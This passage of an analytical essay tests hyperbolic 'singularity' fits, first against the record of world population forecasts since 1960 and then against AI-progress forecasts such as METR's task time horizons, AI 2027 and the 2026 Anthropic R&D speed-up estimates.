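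A slowdown in growth shows up in the implied date sooner than in the total population, because the total includes all past growth. If growth falls from 2% to 1.5%, next year's population is only half a percent smaller than it would have been, but the implied date immediately moves from 50 to 67 years away. In 1990 the implied date was 20 years later than the date in the 1960 forecast, while the population was still above the 1960 curve.

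However, a single year's growth rate can give a misleading date. In 1960, during the famine in China, world growth of 1.58% implied a singularity in 2023. Growth rebounded to its peak in 1963 (the same peak year given in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), and the implied date moved to 2007. This 16-year shift did not mean that the singularity was really closer, so it is safer to average growth over several years.

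The years in which the population reached each new billion provide such an average. On a simple hyperbola, if the population takes T years to grow from N − 1 billion to N billion, the singularity comes (N − 1) × T years after it reaches N billion. The table applies this rule to the years Johansen and Sornette list.

| Population | Year reached | Years for the last billion | Implied singularity date |
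|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1960 | 33 | 2026 |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 14 | 2016 |
| 5 billion | 1987 | 13 | 2039 |
| 6 billion | 1999 | 12 | 2059 |

The fourth billion took 14 years, so a simple hyperbola required the fifth to take only about eight. It took 13, which still looked like continued acceleration because each billion had taken less time than the one before. Rounding to whole years can shift the calculated singularity dates by several years, but not by the 23 years between the second and third rows. Umpleby called population "still ahead of schedule" in a letter published in the year of the fifth billion, when this calculation already put the singularity in 2039.

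The date will probably keep moving later. Statistics Times reports a UN projection of 0.5% growth in 2046, which would imply a singularity in 2246. When growth reaches zero, the formula no longer gives a date.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues fitted a new formula to the slowdown, in which population since about 1966 is proportional to the number of years since 1919, raised to the power 1.1. The formula describes much of the slowdown, but its growth rate for 2025, about 1.0%, is already above the actual 0.84%, and its population never peaks.

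### Two refits of the 1960 curve

Sebastian von Hoerner, a German astrophysicist who worked on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, concluded in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975) that emigration to other planets could not relieve overcrowding. After about 500 years, even a civilisation that travelled at almost the speed of light could not reach new planets fast enough to absorb 2% population growth.

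He also recalculated the 1960 paper's date from the 1972 population, using nearly the same method as above but replacing the latest growth rate with a long-run rule that the rate equals the population multiplied by 5.0 × 10^−12. For 3.73 billion people this gives 1.87% a year, which leaves 54 years and puts the singularity in 2026 again. The 2.0% growth rate he reported for 1972 would have given 2022. His agreement with the 1960 paper is weak confirmation, because both calculations relied on much the same two thousand years of population history.

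Von Hoerner also drew a 1/N plot, fifty years before Yakovenko, and saw no sign of a slowdown up to 1970. His reading of the plot was fair, but *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) found that his curve would have required about 25 billion people by the time the paper was written, when there were about 7.5 billion.

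They also revised von Hoerner's forecasts for energy. He had calculated that waste heat would warm the planet by 1 °C once energy use had grown 317-fold, which would take 82 years at the 7% annual growth then usual in Western countries. World energy use has since grown by about 2% a year. At that rate a 317-fold increase takes 288 years, which moves the date from the 2050s to about 2260. This forecast assumed exponential growth, so a slowdown can delay the dates of exponential forecasts by centuries, as well as those of hyperbolic ones.

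The physicist Brandon Carter did move the population date. Carter (2011), in *Hominid evolution*, fitted a simple hyperbola to UN figures up to about 2000 and got

N = 240 billion/(2040 − t).

Carter's date is 13 years later than the 1960 one, more than twice the 1960 margin of error. He wrote that no significant deviation from hyperbolic growth was yet clearly visible. The population total for 2000 supports this, since his curve gives 6.0 billion people, within 3% of the actual figure. But the curve also implies growth of 2.5% that year, almost twice the actual 1.35%. By 2025 it gives 16 billion people, nearly double the real population.

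Moving the date to 2040 kept the curve close to the totals and hid the slowdown. The growth rate for 2000 implied a date of 2074, so even the revised date was 34 years too early by that measure. A later singularity date can look like a small correction to a sound model even after the model has stopped working.

### Which forecasts are still open

Korotayev's dates of 2027 and 2029 come first, but they may pass without a clear result because there is no agreed definition of a turning point. Yakovenko's 2030 forecast is much easier to check, and it will almost certainly fail because births still far exceed deaths.

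Johansen and Sornette's population forecast has already failed the stricter test set out at the start, because growth has been slowing for more than fifty years. Their forecast for the Dow remains open until 2062, the end of its margin of error.

Roodman's forecast for world output is harder to judge. The formula for the implied date also applies to output, but with his estimate of k, about 1.8, it becomes t + 1.8/r. The next table uses rounded average growth rates for four decades and sets t to the middle of each decade.

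| Decade | Growth in world output | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 5% | 2001 |
| 1970s | 4% | 2020 |
| 1980s | 3% | 2045 |
| 2010s | 3% | 2075 |

At first, the forecast date for output moved later by more than one year per year, as it did for population. Since the 1980s it has moved later by about one year per year, as it would under exponential growth. Population growth has kept slowing, whereas output growth has mostly stopped accelerating. A return to acceleration would therefore be a smaller change for output than for population.

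If output followed a hyperbola with k = 1.8 that became infinite in 2047, with no shocks, it would grow by about 8.6% in 2026, almost three times the actual rate. Roodman's model allows large shocks, so this gap does not rule out his date. The gap is even weaker evidence against Hanson's forecast of a sudden change.

### What the fits got right

Population growth accelerated over the long run, and a hyperbola captured this better than an exponential curve. A simple test uses two figures from Johansen and Sornette: 600 million people in 1600 and 1 billion in 1804. Projecting both curves from those two points gives these results for 1960.

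| Method | Population in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.5 billion |
| Simple hyperbola | 2.0 billion |
| Actual | 3.0 billion |

Both were far too low, but the hyperbola was closer. The figure for 1600 is an estimate, so the size of the gap is only approximate.

The acceleration was less regular than a single curve suggests. Von Hoerner found that population and its growth rate had both risen about 40-fold in two thousand years, staying proportional to within about 10%. But a 40-fold rise to 3.73 billion implies a starting population of only 93 million, well below the published estimates for the year 1. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues found roughly constant growth rates in several periods, including 1100 to 1680, and a nearly hyperbolic rise from about 1790 to 1966. They smoothed their data first, which makes the pattern look neater, but the later acceleration is too large for smoothing to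 explain.

The near-term forecasts were also useful. The 1960 equation's totals stayed within about 12% of the actual population until 2000, so they would have helped people planning food supplies or schools in the 1960s prepare for rapid growth. But assuming a constant growth rate would have worked about as well, so this success is not evidence for a singularity.

The forecasters were also right that the old pattern had to end. Von Hoerner predicted "some drastic change within the next few decades", not an infinite population, even though his own plot showed no slowdown. Carter and Yakovenko later gave biological reasons for a limit. Carter argued that 1/r, the time scale of growth, could not fall much below a human generation of about 20 years, while Yakovenko compared it with a human lifespan. At its lowest, in 1963, 1/r was 44 years, so it could not have halved many more times.

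As with Kapitza's similar argument, such a limit explains the end of the acceleration but not the slowdown that followed, which came from smaller families. The world had not reached the limit of its food supply either. Mullan and Haqq-Misra estimate that existing farmland, at 2012 crop yields, could feed about 17 billion people if everyone ate a vegetarian diet and wasted nothing, far more than the peak of about 10.3 billion that the UN Population Division projects.

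## Fitted curves of AI progress, tested against this record

World population growth stopped accelerating because people had smaller families. That constraint doesn't apply to AI, and researchers can use each generation of models to help build the next, so some forecasters have fitted accelerating curves to AI progress itself. Most of the dates they forecast fall between 2027 and 2034. Their main data series starts in 2019, so they have a much shorter record than the population forecasters had.

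### The length of task a model can complete

That series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the time people need increases. The time horizon is the human working time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, although it usually finishes them much faster.

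Between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth looks faster the later the fit starts, as it would on a hyperbola, but a single change of pace around 2024 would produce the same pattern. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. After a revision in which more than half of the 228 tasks were new or updated, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was a fifth shorter.

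METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola for models up to March 2025, but the comparison includes little of the period of faster growth. METR also rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown. As with Kapitza's population ceilings, data from before a slowdown can't show where the curve would level off.

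Doubling times offer a more direct check, because on a hyperbola they shrink in a straight line to zero at the singularity date. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025, up to August. Extending that decline gives a doubling time of about 75 days by April 2026 and a singularity in the summer of 2027.

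That month, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave two estimates of the current doubling time, 4 months and 4.5 months. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gave 4 months, and reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The doubling time is clearly shorter than it was before 2024, but there is little sign that it has kept shrinking since 2025.

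A single new model can change the estimated doubling time, however. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had scored about five. At that rate, the horizon doubles in roughly two months. But the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5, and the high end would mean a doubling every three weeks.

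The margin was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its newest tests include much longer tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

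### Infinity after ten first doublings

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI progressing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. One version of the timelines model behind it assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the total time for all of them is

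D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D/(1 − 0.9) = 10D.

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the length of the first. After n doublings, the horizon is 2^n times its starting value H0 and the time left is 10D × 0.9^n. Eliminating n gives

H = H0 × (10D/(t0 − t))^k, where k = ln 2/(−ln 0.9), or about 6.6.

This is a hyperbola like those fitted to population, with a larger exponent. The doubling time is always a tenth of the time left.

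The date is very sensitive to both assumptions. The next table starts the first doubling in March 2025.

| Each doubling is shorter by | First doubling takes 4 months | First doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | November 2031 | November 2036 |
| 10% | July 2028 | January 2031 |
| 20% | November 2026 | February 2028 |

An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because it means only that a model succeeds more than half the time on tasks of any length. The case for acceleration is that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. That is a reasonable argument that the doubling time will shrink eventually, but it doesn't establish when the shrinking starts or why it should be 10%.

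In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the model, objecting that the 10% rule had little evidence behind it and fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. Titotal also pointed out that the starting horizon hardly affects the result. If the goal is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and D is four months, a forecast that starts at 15 seconds gets there less than five months after one that starts at 15 minutes, even though its starting horizon is 60 times shorter. With a constant four-month doubling time, the gap would be two years.

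Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the corrections and revised the model. He replied that the curve was meant to describe progress from 2025 onwards, not the earlier record. That answers the complaint about the poor fit, but it also means the earlier record can't be used as evidence for the curve.

The 10% rule looks better against METR's revised estimates than it did then. The table below lists values for two curves that pass through the estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, one with a constant doubling time of 3.7 months and one following the 10% rule.

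| Model and date | Constant doubling time | 10% rule | METR's estimate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour (0.5–1.8) |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 8.5 hours | 9.3 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) |

The 10% rule comes close to GPT-4's horizon, unlike the constant doubling time. But slow growth until 2024 followed by faster growth at a constant rate would also fit. The constant-rate and 10% curves are indistinguishable from 2025 to early 2026. By the end of 2026, the constant rate gives about 60 hours and the 10% rule about 190, and the 10% curve becomes infinite in June 2028. METR's older tasks ran out just before the two forecasts began to differ.

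### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates later and then earlier again. Early evidence suggested that *AI 2027* had predicted progress that was too fast. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds four times in five) of 25 minutes. A commenter on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the scenario's accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of that year. Going from 25 minutes to four hours would have taken more than three doublings in under five months.

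Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as an AI system that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to lose one or the other. One reason for the change was the new estimate of the doubling time, which he cut from 5.5 months to 4. Another was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this second change alone moves the forecast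 by about six months, and it rests on his judgement of what an automated coder requires, not on a measurement of how fast AI is improving.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that experts strongly disagree about how far the trend should accelerate. They began to favour another measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

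The population dates moved later as growth fell behind the curves, while the AI dates have recently moved closer because progress sped up, which counts in their favour. But a date that has moved about two years in each direction since April 2025 is still very uncertain.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The largest recent change in these forecasts followed a single report by METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR used an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year, and since October 2025 it has risen by about 29 a year. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

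METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

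dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published graph and found that it also fits a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller speed-up is harder to exclude. This matters for extrapolation because a jump may not happen again.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures and several methods to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

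| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste (judgement about what to try next) | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up in software research for each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The project's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

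The first four methods give dates in 2027 and 2028 without modeling how automation would speed up further progress. These forecasts therefore depend on recent trends continuing for a year or two and on the chosen threshold being set correctly, not on a singularity. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, since much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and from METR's report on it.

The full model gives the earliest date and deserves the most caution. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Keeping only the simulated histories that match the observation assumes the model is otherwise sound, but such a miss suggests it may not be. When Lifland and colleagues also required the histories to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast date moved later. They describe their search for the model's mistakes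 as highly preliminary.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. This forecast depends on its condition, as did the one in the subtitle of the 1960 paper. METR's index shows one speed before October 2025 and another after, but a single change of speed can't show whether another will follow. Garfinkel raised the same difficulty about the Industrial Revolution.

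### Measures without a natural scale

A doubling of population has a clear meaning because people can be counted, but AI capability has no comparable unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale has equal steps, so a claim that AI is improving "exponentially" may describe the scale more than the AI. The same models can follow a straight line on an index of test scores and an exponential on METR's time horizon, and a trend that is hyperbolic on one scale need not be hyperbolic on another.

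*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows how this affects METR's trend. It uses METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, then climbs steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

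The best models crossed that easy stretch between 2023, with GPT-4, and early 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale. The scale can't explain all of it, because the horizon then rose from one hour to more than five in nine months on the steeper part of the scale.

The trend holds up well against one source of error, uncertainty in the human completion times. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including for tasks that some people had failed, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could still be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date for reaching any given horizon by about five months at the current pace.

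It is less clear whether success on tests carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared results on these tasks with figures on real research work at OpenAI and Google. The test scores converted to an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly since June than METR's trend would suggest.

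Some of this gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of real tasks are impossible for anyone, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon. Anthropic's models may also be well ahead of the ones in these figures. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is a strong reason not to treat the tests as a direct measure of how much research AI can do alone.

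METR's November tests support this caution. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A singularity on a Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026, Pedersen (2026) fitted hyperbolas to five indicators of AI progress in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* and dated the singularity to a specific millisecond in 2034, with a countdown. The essay is partly a joke, like the 1960 forecast's choice of Friday the 13th, but it explains its method. The five indicators are scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

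Pedersen fitted this curve to each indicator:

y = k/(ts − t) + c.

Here, ts is the singularity date and k and c are constants that set the scale. For each indicator, Pedersen tried many dates and looked for one that fitted better than both earlier and later dates. Four indicators had no such date, because their fit kept improving as the date moved towards infinity, where the hyperbola becomes a straight line. Only the count of papers had a best date, so the forecast depends entirely on that series. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

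Pedersen compared the hyperbola with a straight line, but an exponential would have been a more useful alternative, because it also bends upwards and the method therefore gives it a finite singularity date. If a series grows exponentially at a rate b, the best-fitting hyperbola of this form becomes infinite about 2/b years after the middle of the data. For a savings account earning 5% a year, that is about 40 years after the middle of its record. The 2034 date is therefore no evidence that even the number of papers is growing hyperbolically.

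The data also don't support Pedersen's conclusion that machines are improving at a constant rate and that only human excitement is accelerating. MMLU scores can't go above 100%, so they have to flatten as models approach that limit. Pedersen took the logarithm of the text per dollar before fitting it, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth. The share of code has only two data points, which any curve of this kind fits perfectly.

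### Counting androids

*When will androids outnumber humans?* treats humanoid robots as a second population and examines when it might become as large as the human one. The count excludes software, so it measures something quite different from the progress METR tracks.

Its main curve runs from 10,000 androids in 2025 to one billion in 2050, both figures taken from other people's estimates and scenarios. For the years between, the paper takes the shape of a Morgan Stanley scenario for the United States and scales it up to the world. The curve is not based on an observed trend, so the close fit shows only that the equation can reproduce the scenario.

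The number of androids on the curve doubles about every ten months in the first five years but takes about seven years to double by 2048–2050, so the curve is not hyperbolic. Even if the doubling time then stayed at seven years, androids would not match the UN's projected human population until the mid-2070s.

A faster route requires androids to build androids. The paper describes this with a ratio:

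P = (r/δ) × exp(K × a).

Here r is the number of new androids that each working android makes in a year, δ is the share that wear out each year, and a is the number of androids in billions. The constant K sets how much more productive each android becomes as their number grows. If P is above 1, each android makes more than one new android before it wears out, so the population can grow without human factories.

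If K is positive and nothing else limits production, growth on this route reaches infinity in finite time. But nobody has data on r or K, because androids don't yet reproduce in this sense. The paper reaches parity by 2050 only in a deliberately extreme test, and presents that result as a mathematical boundary, not a forecast. It also finds that the threshold at P = 1 is more robust than the crossover date, which depends strongly on the scenario. The threshold is the paper's most useful result because it gives researchers something to measure before any take-off.

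### What could stop growing

The population forecasts failed because they extrapolated total population without accounting for what kept its growth accelerating. AI progress depends on inputs that include computing power, researchers, data and money. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow progress unless AI made up the difference.

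AI may now be making up some of the shortfall. Millions of copies of a model could do the work of many researchers, which would remove the limit that human birth rates place on Kremer's loop between people and ideas. But the copies and their experiments need chips. AI would also have to choose worthwhile research directions, and it is still weak at this in METR's tests.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But the population record shows that a slowdown can come with little warning. Von Hoerner still saw no slowdown on his plot more than a decade after population growth had peaked.

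### Forecasts that were too slow

The failed population dates do not show that AI progress will be slow. In 2026, even forecasters known for predicting early dates underestimated its pace. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. In November, the speed-up at Anthropic surprised them again.

Cotra made a similar mistake. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. She started from the average growth since 2019, but the recent trend was faster. Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, and doubling every four months from there would give nearly 70 hours by December.

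Many demographers made the same mistake about population in the 1950s. But population was still "ahead of schedule" in 1987, long after its growth had begun to slow. A run of forecasts that were too low therefore shows that progress has been fast, but not that it will keep accelerating.

The AI forecasts also require much less extrapolation than the doomsday date, which required infinitely many doublings. Kokotajlo now thinks an automated coder needs an 80% time horizon of 2,000 hours, or a working year. That is just over six doublings from Naam's 26.7 hours in September 2026, so at a constant four months per doubling it would arrive around October 2028. This calculation doesn't depend on a hyperbola, but it could still be wrong if the threshold is wrong or if the starting figure, which was converted from test scores, is inaccurate.

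### Fast progress and ordinary economic growth

A four-month doubling time means the time horizon grows eightfold in a year. World output is still growing only about 3% a year. For output to accelerate as it does in Roodman's model, AI would have to make the rest of the economy more productive, and the growth figures show no such acceleration yet.

There are good reasons for a delay. METR warns that even a model with an eight-hour horizon could not automate most jobs, because real work depends on background knowledge, other people and goals that are hard to score. Companies also need time to reorganise around a new technology.

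AI research could speed up a great deal without much effect on economic output, because better models raise output only once other businesses use them. Slow economic growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. It is stronger evidence against the idea that fast progress on tests soon produces equally fast economic growth, because test scores have risen quickly for several years while output growth has stayed near 3%.
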